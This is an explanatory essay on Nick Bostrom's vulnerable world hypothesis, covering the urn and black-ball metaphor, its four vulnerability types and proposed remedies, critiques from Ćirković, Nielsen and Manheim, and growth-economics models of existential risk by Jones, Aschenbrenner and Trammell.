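# How the vulnerable world hypothesis and its black-ball image were received in scholarship and policy

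## What does the vulnerable world hypothesis claim?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first becomes far better at policing individuals and governing states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named and developed the idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He led the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, from its founding in 2005 until it closed in 2024.

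The argument circulated for about a year before it reached a journal. Bostrom put a working paper on his website in 2018, and the economist Robin Hanson had already replied to it by 16 November of that year, in a blog post called *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018). Bostrom then presented it on stage at the 2019 TED conference in Vancouver, an appearance covered in Inverse's *How to Protect Humanity From the Invention That Inadvertently Kills Us All* (2019), and the journal *Global Policy* printed the final version in November 2019. It rarely matters which version a later writer had read. A forum post announcing the working paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, copied out its main definitions and its whole conclusion, and they match the journal text almost word for word. (One small change: the working paper recommended better ways to monitor "activities" in biology labs, and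 the journal version has "scientists".)

In a speech to the House of Lords on 28 November 1945, the philosopher Bertrand Russell asked whether a scientific society can continue to exist or must destroy itself (Hansard, 1945). He wanted a single international body, strong enough to fight a great power, to hold all atomic energy. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists the speech as an early, imprecise expression of the hypothesis.

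### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom begins by comparing human creativity to pulling balls out of a giant urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial. Others have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody has drawn one yet, and he attributes this to luck, since he sees no sign that humanity has been especially careful or wise about what it invents. People cannot put a ball back after drawing it. If the urn contains a black ball and research continues, someone will eventually draw it.

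The words "by default" matter because they mean that a differently organized world might survive the technology. If it destroyed its inventors under any institutions, there would be nothing left to discuss. Most of the paper is about what that different organization would have to be. *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a popular restatement by Bostrom and van der Merwe for the magazine Aeon, kept the urn but shortened the definition to a technology that "invariably" destroys its civilization, which makes the black ball sound deadlier than the argument needs.

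There is no clear historical example of a black ball. Bostrom notes that European ships and weapons were something like one for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, but those peoples had not invented them. A few local populations, such as the Easter Islanders, may have ruined themselves by cutting down their forests, but he mentions them only in a footnote because no whole civilization fell. So he uses a counterfactual he calls "easy nukes".

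In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed extracting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb built on that principle turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had been enough to put together a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right way.

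Szilard would have faced an immediate dilemma, because he could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without giving a reason, and the reason was the dangerous knowledge itself. If he and Albert Einstein convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories, the physicists who lost their field would wonder why, and some would work it out. One would tell a colleague in order to show that he knew the secret, and another would publish because he thought the ban was wrong. Even with perfect secrecy in America, scientists abroad would discover the same thing on their own.

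The government could restrict the materials instead. It could hardly eliminate metal, but it could ban glass production and seize batteries. Enough glass and batteries would remain for extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious to destroy many cities. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, society eventually ends up without electricity or glass, and with paid informants, police raids on private homes and execution on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build another, and the danger returns as soon as somebody relearns how to make sheet glass and generators.

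The thought experiment is persuasive because it changes one fact of physics and leaves people and governments as they were. The difficulty of making fissile material has done much to keep nuclear weapons in few hands, and Szilard could not have known about that difficulty when he set out on his walk. The thought experiment gives no evidence that any real technology is as cheap and destructive as the imagined bomb; that claim comes from the hypothesis, which needs separate support.

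### The hypothesis in its exact form

Bostrom first states the hypothesis loosely, as the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. He then states it more precisely, as the claim that if people keep developing technology, they will eventually reach "a set of capabilities" that makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

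The precise version of the hypothesis concerns a set of capabilities, so several inventions that are harmless on their own could do the damage together, whereas the urn image has a single fatal ball. The precise version is also about devastation, while a black ball is defined as causing destruction. Someone can accept the hypothesis without believing that the dangerous capability is near or having any idea what it will be. Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, to include scientific ideas, institutional designs, ideologies and memes as well as machines.

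The "semi-anarchic default condition" is his name for the present world order, or any other with these features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 percent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
- Limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, above all where states see vital security interests at stake.
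- Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, "the apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom's term "semi-anarchic" also covers states' incomplete control over individuals. He points out that even well-run states fail to prevent every murder, and that societies live with this because one murderer can do only limited harm. The "semi" means that both kinds of anarchy come in degrees.

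Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. By his estimate, this is more than double the combined death toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War as a share of world population. He estimates that world GDP fell by 15 percent or less during the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

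Bostrom describes a variant of the hypothesis that sets the threshold at human extinction, but he chose a lower threshold for the main version. He wants to know whether the consequences of carrying on as now would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic political change, and consequences well short of extinction might be. The lower threshold makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy but reduces the harm it implies, so anyone using the argument cannot simply treat an estimate of the probability of extinction as an estimate of the probability that the hypothesis is true.

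Bostrom also holds that the hypothesis can be true even when no vulnerability is open. A vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the dangerous capability, and it closes when an affordable defence arrives or people lose the capability. The world is "stabilized" against a vulnerability when it has changed enough to keep the vulnerability from leading to catastrophe. In *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), an interview published by Gulan Media, Bostrom was asked whether humanity already lives in a vulnerable world. He answered that AI and biotechnology were "still at least a little bit off" from being able to destroy civilization.

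### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes is the standard example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability: a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, the technology might not qualify, since most cities would probably survive. It would qualify if the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, because one success anywhere would be enough. A bomb that anyone can make at home also qualifies, even though no single user could ruin civilization with it, because hundreds of people acting separately would each destroy a city.

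In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can cause devastation and have incentives to do it, even if their motives are ordinary. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s each superpower had nuclear forces, many of them on submarines, that could survive an attack and hit back, so neither gained much by striking first. Bostrom imagines a world where submarines are easy to track, one explosion wrecks other weapons over a much wider radius, and nobody can detect a launch in time. Whoever strikes first in that world survives more or less unscathed and the other side is destroyed, so each has reason to attack out of fear that the other will. He also includes the case of a developer racing to build superintelligent machines, who must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to somebody more reckless. Nobody in that race wants a disaster, but each developer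 risks one that would harm everyone.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people, none of them powerful, each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation. In Bostrom's example, which he calls "worse global warming", the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one, so ordinary driving, heating and farming lead to 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three. Cheaper fossil fuels and costlier alternatives would make the problem worse.

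In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and discovering the technology normally leads to unintended devastation. Bostrom's example, "surprising strangelets", is a high-energy physics experiment that starts converting ordinary matter into strange matter and so destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this possibility and found the chance negligible. Bostrom does not dispute the finding, but he points out that analyses can contain mistakes. American scientists calculated that the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

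Bostrom counts a case as Type-0 only if the people in charge would go ahead even if they were perfectly coordinated, because they sincerely and wrongly expect the benefits to outweigh the harms. The Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If they had been right, and had known of a 1 percent chance but gone ahead for fear of a German bomb, the disaster would have resulted from rivalry as well as bad luck, and the case would belong largely to Type-2a.

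### Four responses

Because the hypothesis includes an exception, Bostrom can derive possible remedies from its wording. These are to stop technological development, change people's motives so that they no longer vary so widely, make preventive policing extremely effective, or establish effective global governance. He thinks restricting technology and changing motives hold only limited promise.

Bostrom defines technology so broadly that halting it completely would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic, and that if it did succeed, the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does support selective restraint, and would discourage work on laser enrichment of uranium, for instance, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy could hardly compensate for an easier way to make nuclear weapons.

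The general rule behind this is the principle of differential technological development, which Bostrom first stated in a 2002 paper. The principle is to slow down dangerous and harmful technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against it. Even if every possible technology will be invented sooner or later, it still matters whether the vaccine comes before the pathogen, and a delay may let a technology arrive in a better-governed world. The principle assumes that people can tell something about a ball before they draw it, and Bostrom amends the urn to allow for that. In his view, the principle cannot deal with a danger that persists, where defence stays much harder than attack or where attack keeps the advantage even once technology has developed as far as it can.

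How much changing people's motives would help depends on who has to change. Some Type-1 technologies need only one willing user in the world to cause catastrophe, so reducing the apocalyptic residual does little unless it reaches zero. Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk by far less than half. Changing motives looks more promising for Type-2a, because fewer actors are involved. A safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries that regard each other as Finland and Sweden do, and making a handful of governments more peaceable, though hard, is easier than converting every would-be mass murderer.

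Bostrom illustrates Type-2b with a small calculation. Suppose that almost everyone can take an action that saves them a fraction *X* of their yearly income, and that civilization collapses if half the world's population takes it. Few people would take it at *X* = 0, but more would as *X* grows. Bostrom guesses that less than 1 percent might be enough to tempt half of humanity, citing how little most people give to global charity. Now suppose that a moral awakening doubles the tempting amount from 1 percent to 2. This averts disaster only if the gain is between 1 and 2 percent of income. With a larger gain, half of humanity would still take the action, and with a smaller one, too few would have taken it even without the awakening. The figures are illustrative and the charity comparison is loose (as he admits, people may give up more to avoid doing harm than they would to do good), but with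 other figures the awakening would still help only if the gain fell between the old and new tempting amounts.

Bostrom argues that more familiar safeguards also fail to cover the whole range of black balls, though he regards several of them as good ways to handle particular threats. Secrecy cannot stop independent rediscovery, and controls on materials are useless once the ingredients are available everywhere. Deterrence does not work on people who will accept any punishment, and one actor's caution achieves little if others go ahead anyway.

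The two remaining measures, preventive policing and global governance, are general ones. Bostrom uses "preventive policing" to mean a state's capacity to stop, with extremely high reliability, any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act, including people whom no penalty deters. The paper's extreme version is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones. He uses "global governance" to mean the capacity to solve the gravest problems between states even when each state has strong incentives to defect. Bostrom and van der Merwe define effective global governance as a world order with one decision-making entity, a "singleton", which they say could be a world government, a dominant power or a very robust system of cooperation.

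| Vulnerability | Would preventive policing help? | Would global governance help? |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1, easy nukes | Yes; it may be the only thing that does | Yes, where some states refuse to police |
| Type-2a, safe first strike | Doubtful; it might make matters worse | Yes; it is the main remedy |
| Type-2b, worse global warming | Usually not essential | Yes, to stop states free-riding |
| Type-0, surprising strangelets | Not directly | Not directly |

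For Type-1 vulnerabilities, Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from causing mass destruction, which today would mean more than 8,000 people. If each of them could destroy a city, arresting them afterwards would be too late. In the case of worse global warming, emissions take time to build up, so a state can fine polluters afterwards, and it does no great harm if a few escape. In the first-strike case the state itself is the danger, and Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments with strong control over their own populations.

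Some dangers call for both measures. If one malicious release of a pathogen could kill billions, every country has to police its laboratories and citizens almost perfectly, and a single state that declined, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would expose all the others. Bostrom calls such a state delinquent and compares it to a failed state that harbours pirates. The argument is most demanding here because it moves from what a government may do at home to what other countries may force it to do.

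Bostrom claims that the two measures together would stabilize the world against "most vulnerabilities". The "most" is needed because the measures might not prevent a Type-0 catastrophe. The table's entries for Type-0 are inferred from his definition, not from any verdict he gives. If well-coordinated people would sincerely choose to run the fatal experiment, better coordination would not save them, though a world authority could at least make everyone wait for a second analysis. In a footnote he concedes that leaders with great powers of surveillance might be either more or less prone to foolish decisions of this kind. Bostrom and van der Merwe left Type-0 out of their popular version, so readers who know only that version have seen a simpler argument in which every danger has a matching remedy.

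### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom does not assert that the hypothesis is true. He calls that "an open question" but writes that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He claims to contribute a set of concepts that bring neglected considerations to the surface. Bostrom and van der Merwe repeated the disclaimer two years later.

On policy, Bostrom claims only a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance, preventive policing and global governance, meaning a reason that other reasons can outweigh. He says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He mentions some risks, including that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never give up power. But he says he discusses the downsides only briefly because they are already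 well known, and he offers "no judgment about the overall balance".

A commenter under the forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* protested that critics keep misreading Bostrom on mass surveillance. The misreading is partly understandable, because Bostrom calls the protection that surveillance and global governance would offer "a considerable reason in favor" of bringing them about. He also warns that once a vulnerability is spotted, there might be too little time to build a defence from nothing. He ends by telling anyone with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental change in those areas may be the only general solution. Readers will interpret the paper differently depending on whether they give more weight to its disclaimers or to this closing paragraph.

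### Image, hypothesis and policy

The paper has three layers: the image of the urn and its black ball; the hypothesis, with its conditional, exception and threshold; and the policy conclusions. Later writers can use any of these without the others, and recognizing this clears up much of the confusion. A journalist can call a new technology a black ball without having a view on whether civilization needs new institutions to survive. A philosopher can accept the hypothesis and still reject a world government because they think it would be a worse risk than the one it removes.

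The policy layer has two parts. The general measures are near-perfect preventive policing and strong global governance, and the case for them depends heavily on the hypothesis. The partial measures are safeguards for a single field, which Bostrom suggests as a prudent place to start. Most of his examples come from biology: background checks for staff in certain laboratories, better tracking of key materials, know-your-customer rules for suppliers, and having a few closely monitored providers sell DNA synthesis as a service instead of letting anyone buy the machines. He warns that such measures cover only some scenarios and perhaps only for a time. They also need much less argument, because someone who thinks the hypothesis is false can still support all of them to prevent an ordinary outbreak. Support for laboratory checks is therefore very weak evidence of belief in a vulnerable world.

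Evidence of the paper's influence is strongest where a writer cites the paper and argues with it, as Hanson did within weeks or months of its first circulation. A passing citation, in a footnote or a list of works on catastrophic risk, shows little more than that the writer knew of the paper. If a writer mentions urns and black balls without stating the hypothesis, that shows that the metaphor has spread.

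A parallel measure is a policy that resembles one of Bostrom's proposals but whose documents do not mention him. The resemblance is not evidence of influence, because similar policies can predate his work. For example, American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens already had to assess the suitability of employees with access to them, under 2017 federal guidance that Bostrom cites in his footnotes. His working paper came out the following year. He traces the growing importance of such controls to the anthrax letters of 2001.

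## Is drawing balls from an urn a good model of invention?

Bostrom concedes in his first footnote that the urn metaphor has important limitations, and the most serious one appears when he turns to policy. In the plain urn, the colour of each ball comes as "a complete surprise", so people can only keep drawing or stop. Differential technological development makes no sense in this model, as Bostrom says, because it requires people to choose between balls.

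Bostrom suggests four changes to make the urn image more realistic. The balls might have different textures that give a clue to their colour. Strings or elastic bands might connect some of the balls, so that pulling one out drags others along. The urn might be shaped like a tube, because some technologies have to come before others (no society is likely to use both jet planes and flint axes). A crowd of prospectors might be reaching in for "gold and glory, and citations", rather than one careful hand.

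Not all of these changes help a society that wants to avoid a black ball. Texture lets it choose which balls to draw. Strings mean that caution has to start before the dangerous invention, so Bostrom asks people to think twice before speeding up DNA synthesis machines, a useful technology that would make some very bad ones easier to develop. A tubular urn has places where a society could delay invention, but a white ball it wants may also sit behind a dangerous one.

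A hint about a ball's colour that would be quite reliable for one careful person is much less useful when many people can draw. In a footnote on secrecy, Bostrom describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which somebody will probably take a bad step if many people can each take it on their own and judge it differently. Suppose 20 laboratories can feel the same suspicious ball, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one of them pulls it out is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent.

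These repairs make the urn almost a different model. But Bostrom gives them only one paragraph, in the middle of the paper, and his conclusion returns to the plain version, which most readers remember and most critics attack.

### Can anyone look inside?

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment written for *Global Policy*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats technological change as essentially random. Ćirković accepts the urn for philosophical thought experiments but thinks it gives only a very crude picture of the real world. He also thinks it leads Bostrom to apply his remedies too late, since the three features of the semi-anarchic default condition matter only once a dangerous technology is out. Ćirković asks why anybody should wait for that, when invention is itself semi-anarchic and people could try to direct it. He would identify dangerous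 technologies in advance and avoid inventing them.

Ćirković illustrates this with a story about his car, which broke down one morning. A car has tens of thousands of parts, so finding the faulty one looks hopeless to somebody who knows nothing about cars. The repair is routine for a good mechanic, who doesn't know every part in detail but has a rough mental map of which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail. Ćirković thinks Bostrom shows the same kind of despair as the novice when he calls the general relinquishment of technology "exceedingly unpromising". Ćirković wants a map like the mechanic's for technology. This "tech tree", like the ones in computer games, would show which inventions depend on which and mark the risks on each branch.

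The car analogy is weaker than it looks because Bostrom's remark was about halting nearly all inventive activity, whereas he supports selective restraint, which is much closer to replacing one part. Mechanics have also seen many broken cars, but nobody has yet seen a civilization destroy itself with its own invention. Ćirković also writes, a little unfairly, that Bostrom mentions technology policy only in the passage about luck, when it is the subject of the first policy recommendation at the head of the paper. Ćirković does allow that his map could count as a form of the risk assessment that Bostrom lists among possible countermeasures.

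The proposal doesn't depend on the car. Ćirković argues that technology is easier to map than abstract science or art, because engineers develop and test each step and can usually justify it by citing existing technologies. For things nobody can build yet, he points to exploratory engineering, the attempt to work out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly achieve. To fill in the map, he suggests forecasting methods that combine expert surveys, patent analysis and simulation, and that explicitly allow for vague or conflicting criteria. Researchers have already applied one such method to the aerospace industry.

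Ćirković himself raises the obvious objection that the most dangerous discoveries may be the least predictable. A technology that nobody has predicted probably has little connection with existing knowledge, so it will be missing from the map. The worst threats may also work through society rather than explosions, and those would be even harder to model. His example is neurotechnology that biases public debate far more than deepfakes do. He answers the objection with confident claims about limits that proved wrong. Auguste Comte argued that nobody would ever establish the chemical composition of distant stars, Orville Wright said that no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris, and John von Neumann concluded in 1949 that computers had reached their limits. Ćirković places the burden of proof on those who think the mapping is impossible, though he grants that this does not show it can be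 done.

His examples count against the proposal about as much as they support it. Wright, von Neumann and Rutherford are the sort of people one would have asked to draw the map, and a map based on Rutherford's advice would have marked nuclear energy as a dead end. Mapping probably works best for technologies a few steps away, whose components already exist and only need to be combined. It would work worst for surprises like the one in Bostrom's easy-nukes story.

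A good map of possible technologies could also help people who want to do harm. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls that the weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee how little a crude atomic bomb would require, and added that there was a still simpler way, which he would not describe. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out a design. Nielsen compares this to folk tales in which saying a demon's true name summons it. A published tech tree with the black balls marked would likewise show readers which dangerous inventions are possible, so its makers would face Szilard's dilemma about whom to tell, for every field at once.

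### Balls that change colour

Looking inside the urn would settle less than Ćirković hopes if the balls' colours are not fixed. Soon after the working paper appeared, a reader proposed in a forum comment that each ball drawn affects the colour of those still in the urn, and that defensive technologies in particular lighten them. The reader's example was medicine, whose advances over the past century have lowered the risk of a human-caused pandemic. The reader accepted that Bostrom does not say disaster is inevitable, but worried that the simple image would encourage people to restrict science more than they need to.

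Nielsen has come to a similar view. He uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple, easily executed and immensely destructive procedures that are nearly impossible to govern. He first thought that whether such recipes exist depends on the laws of physics and a society's existing technology, but he now thinks it also depends on contingent facts about the world. For example, whether a particular molecule can start a pandemic depends heavily on how well the immune systems exposed to it can make antibodies. Fire is much easier to deal with where there are fire-retardant materials, firefighting equipment and suitable laws.

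A ball can also darken when a later invention makes it more dangerous. The genetic sequence of an extinct virus, for example, is harmless while nobody can make DNA to order, but may become dangerous once anyone can. The forum proposal is therefore reassuring only if people draw the balls that lighten others early enough, which brings back the problem of choosing between balls.

Bostrom's exact wording allows for all of this, since the same set of capabilities can be ruinous in one world and manageable in another. But the urn image is misleading, because it suggests that a ball is already black before anyone draws it.

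David Manheim (2018), in *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, recasts the urn as a search with an explore/exploit tradeoff, a choice between using known options and looking for better ones. Each attempt to explore has some probability of finding a very rewarding technology and some probability of a fatal result. The aim is a strategy that is neither so cautious that humanity never develops advanced technology nor so bold that catastrophe becomes inevitable. Differential technological development, which made no sense in the plain urn model, here means closing off the regions of the search most likely to produce fatal results.

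Manheim admits that nobody can specify the best strategy without knowing how the black balls are distributed. This is worse than ordinary ignorance. In most explore/exploit problems the searcher learns from bad results and does better next time, but here the worst result ends the search. (Manheim's main interest is in a different danger, that an accumulation of white and gray balls might make civilization fragile.)

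If invention is a search, what people find also depends on what they know and what they are looking for. Nielsen points out that people usually find dangerous new weapons by understanding a part of the world better and using that understanding to direct their search, rather than by chance. The urn model leaves out how this understanding helps a cautious society avoid dangerous technologies, and how it helps anyone who wants to find them.

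### Must people eventually draw a black ball?

Bostrom writes that if the urn contains a black ball and research continues, "we will eventually reach it". Whether that follows depends on how the risk changes from one draw to the next.

Suppose every draw carries a 0.1 percent risk of being black. The chance of surviving 1,000 draws is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. After 5,000 draws it is below 1 percent, and it tends to zero with further draws. Now suppose the risk starts at 0.1 percent but shrinks by 0.1 percent of its current size with each draw, so that the second draw carries a risk of 0.0999 percent. Every draw still carries some risk, but the chance of survival never falls below about 37 percent, even if people draw forever.

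A shrinking risk is not always enough to ensure a lasting chance of survival, however. In the last column of the table, the risk is 1 in 1,000 on the first draw, 1 in 1,001 on the second, 1 in 1,002 on the third, and so on. Although the risk on each draw approaches zero, the chance of surviving all the draws also approaches zero as their number grows.

| Draws | Constant risk of 0.1 percent | Risk shrinks by 0.1 percent per draw | Risk of 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 1,001, and so on |
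|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 53.1% | 50.0% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 37.0% | 16.7% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 36.8% | 9.1% |
| No limit | 0% | 36.8% | 0% |

As long as no single draw is certain to be fatal, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the risks of all future draws have a finite sum. A constant risk of 0.001 adds up to infinity. In the middle case the sum is 0.001 + 0.000999 + …, which is exactly 1, and the chance of survival settles near e⁻¹, or 0.368. The fractions in the last column have no finite sum, although their running total grows very slowly.

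The 0.1 percent is only an illustration, and nobody has defined what counts as one draw. But the arithmetic shows that a black ball is certain to be drawn eventually only if the risk per draw never falls, or falls too slowly for the risks to add up to a finite total.

One could also argue that the black ball will "eventually" be drawn by assuming that people will empty the urn. If it holds a fixed number of balls and people keep drawing until none are left, somebody is sure to draw the black one. But invention may not exhaust the possibilities. Nielsen notes that the number of possible designs grows exponentially with their complexity, and he expects that many powerful technologies will never be discovered, however much intelligence or computing power goes into the search. If he is right, the urn could contain a black ball that nobody ever draws.

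Bostrom presents his precise statement of the hypothesis as a more exact form of his loose one, but it claims that people *will* at some point reach the dangerous capabilities, not only that the urn contains them. Elsewhere he gives some grounds for this further claim. Many people are searching, and they repeatedly make the same discoveries independently, which makes it hard to leave any reachable ball in the urn, but this doesn't show that every ball is reachable.

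The reason for any fall in risk also matters. If the risk fell because governments had become much better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other, that would not count against the hypothesis, which makes an exception for this case. The hypothesis would be refuted only if the risk fell far enough while the semi-anarchic default condition lasted, for example because cheap defences were consistently developed before the weapons.

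### What a clean record proves

Bostrom attributes the lack of black balls so far to luck, and Ćirković replies that luck is notoriously difficult to prove in science. The absence of a disaster is poor evidence that people were lucky, but it is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

If humanity had made 1,000 draws, each with a constant 0.3 percent risk of ruin, the chance of all being safe would be only about 5 percent, so a safe record makes a risk that high doubtful. At a risk of 0.1 percent, the chance of the same record would be 37 percent, yet ruin would be almost certain over the next 5,000 draws. A safe record can therefore rule out high constant risks without ruling out one that is fatal in the long run. The tubular urn weakens the inference further, because the early draws all came from near the opening, and the safety of the plough and the steam engine is little evidence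 of what lies deeper in.

The record is also subject to a selection effect, because only survivors can examine it. If a million planets each make 1,000 draws, about 368,000 survive when the risk is 0.1 percent per draw, and about 43 survive when it is 1 percent. Historians on the surviving planets will find the same spotless record in either case. Philosophers disagree about whether being alive should make someone think they live in the safer kind of world, but the clean record adds no further evidence, since every survivor has one.

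The selection effect is strong only for black balls that would kill almost everyone. An event that only just met Bostrom's threshold for devastation would leave at least 85 percent of humanity alive to observe it, so the fact that no invention has yet caused one is evidence about the frequency of such events under past conditions.

Survivors can also study near misses as evidence. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on a set of nuclear near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than 50 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also cites the scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the probability of nuclear war was very low throughout. If experts disagree that much about the most closely watched danger, it is hard to say how much luck there was in the rest of the record.

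In another footnote, Bostrom suggests treating evolutionary adaptations as inventions. Biologists have studied changes that bring an advantage at first but may later lead a species or population to extinction, such as extreme specialization, inbred societies among some spiders, and self-fertilization in flowering plants. These changes are something like black balls, and humans can study them because they happened to other species. The comparison is loose, though, because natural selection works without foresight and people sometimes have it.

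Nielsen thinks a stronger version of the argument from survival is reasonable for accidents but not for deliberate design. Some people reason that a destabilizing form of matter like ice-nine, the substance in Kurt Vonnegut's fiction that freezes any water it touches, cannot be easy to make, or it would already have formed by accident and we would not be here. But the number of ways to arrange water molecules is exponentially large, and billions of years of random events have produced only a minute fraction of them. An adversary who understood water deeply could go more or less straight to the dangerous arrangements.

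Nielsen imagines a planet where such reasoning would mislead the inhabitants. It has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which puts fires out, and wide plains of magnesium sand, each grain covered in a thin layer of oxide. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire. Then somebody learns enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark. The magnesium catches fire, the heat breaks down carbon dioxide and frees more oxygen, and the fire spreads across the plains. (Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry.) The planet's record would have been perfect until its inhabitants' better understanding of chemistry led to the fire.

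### How growth economists model the same question

Some economists have modeled the same problem by letting people choose the pace of invention. Bostrom cites one such paper, Charles Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016), but only in a footnote to the definition of Type-0 accidents. Jones asks how growth theory changes when technologies can save or end lives as well as raise consumption. In his "Russian roulette" model, almost all new ideas are beneficial, but each carries a tiny chance of causing massive loss of life, and a planner decides how long to keep pursuing them.

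How much risk of death is worth accepting for higher consumption depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number usually written γ. If γ = 2, and units are chosen so that a consumption of 1 is just enough to make life worth living, the value of living at consumption *C* is 1 − 1/*C*. For somebody at *C* = 10, doubling consumption raises this value from 0.90 to 0.95, so it would be worth accepting a risk of death of up to about 5 percent. At *C* = 100, doubling raises it only from 0.99 to 0.995, and the acceptable risk falls to about 0.5 percent, because a richer person gains less from doubling and has slightly more to lose by dying.

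Jones concludes that the best rate of growth may be much lower than the feasible one. In the roulette model, if γ is above 1, the planner raises technology to a certain level and then stops. *Life and Growth* is thus close to a plain urn model, except that it has a planner who can stop the drawing, which Bostrom's crowd of prospectors lacks.

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, used similar economics to reach a very different conclusion. In his model, existential risk rises and then falls as a society gets richer, like the "Kuznets curve" that some economists find for pollution. People may be living through a "time of perils", with enough technology to destroy themselves but not yet enough wealth to spend much on safety. Faster growth may then be safer because it shortens the dangerous period. His abstract, reproduced in the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic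 Growth*, adds that if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly, it may be impossible to avert an eventual catastrophe.

A forum commentary, *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, pointed out that Aschenbrenner had tied risk to economic output, whereas representing Bostrom's urn even weakly would have required tying it to the rate of technological change. The commentary partly defended his choice on the grounds that printed ideas do no direct damage, and a civilization could know how to make nuclear weapons and never build any. This is a fair objection to the urn model, in which the draw itself seems to bring the harm. The objection is weaker in the easy-nukes case, where anyone who knew how could build a weapon in an afternoon with glass, metal and a battery.

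Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell later rebuilt the model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) to cover both "state risk", which comes from having a given level of technology, and "transition risk", which comes from developing new technology. They cite *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* for transition risk and write of "draws from Bostrom's urn". The citation is evidence that the image reached formal economics, though through a paper that Bostrom's own institute helped fund. They use the urn to name a kind of risk, and don't assess the hypothesis or Bostrom's proposals for surveillance and global governance.

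They begin with state risk. Let δ be the yearly rate of existential catastrophe, which depends on the level of technology, and let *X* be the sum of δ over all future time. The probability of surviving forever is e⁻ˣ, which is above zero only if *X* is finite. This is the continuous-time version of the rule in the table. Faster growth means fewer years at each level of technology, so it reduces *X* if *X* is finite. If *X* is infinite, a temporary speed-up changes nothing, but a permanent one may occasionally make survival possible. Stopping growth is the worst choice, because δ then stays at its present level and *X* grows without limit. Returning the world to 1924 might lower the yearly risk, they write, but people would have to go through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards again, and with enough replays a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

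Trammell and Aschenbrenner state two limits on this result. The result is no reason to believe that δ will ever fall towards zero, and it applies only if every technology that affects risk speeds up together. In their counterexample, safeguards improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology accelerates. A speed-up can then change *X* from finite to infinite and reduce the chance of survival from positive to zero. This is the economists' version of the argument for differential technological development, which holds that it matters which technologies arrive sooner.

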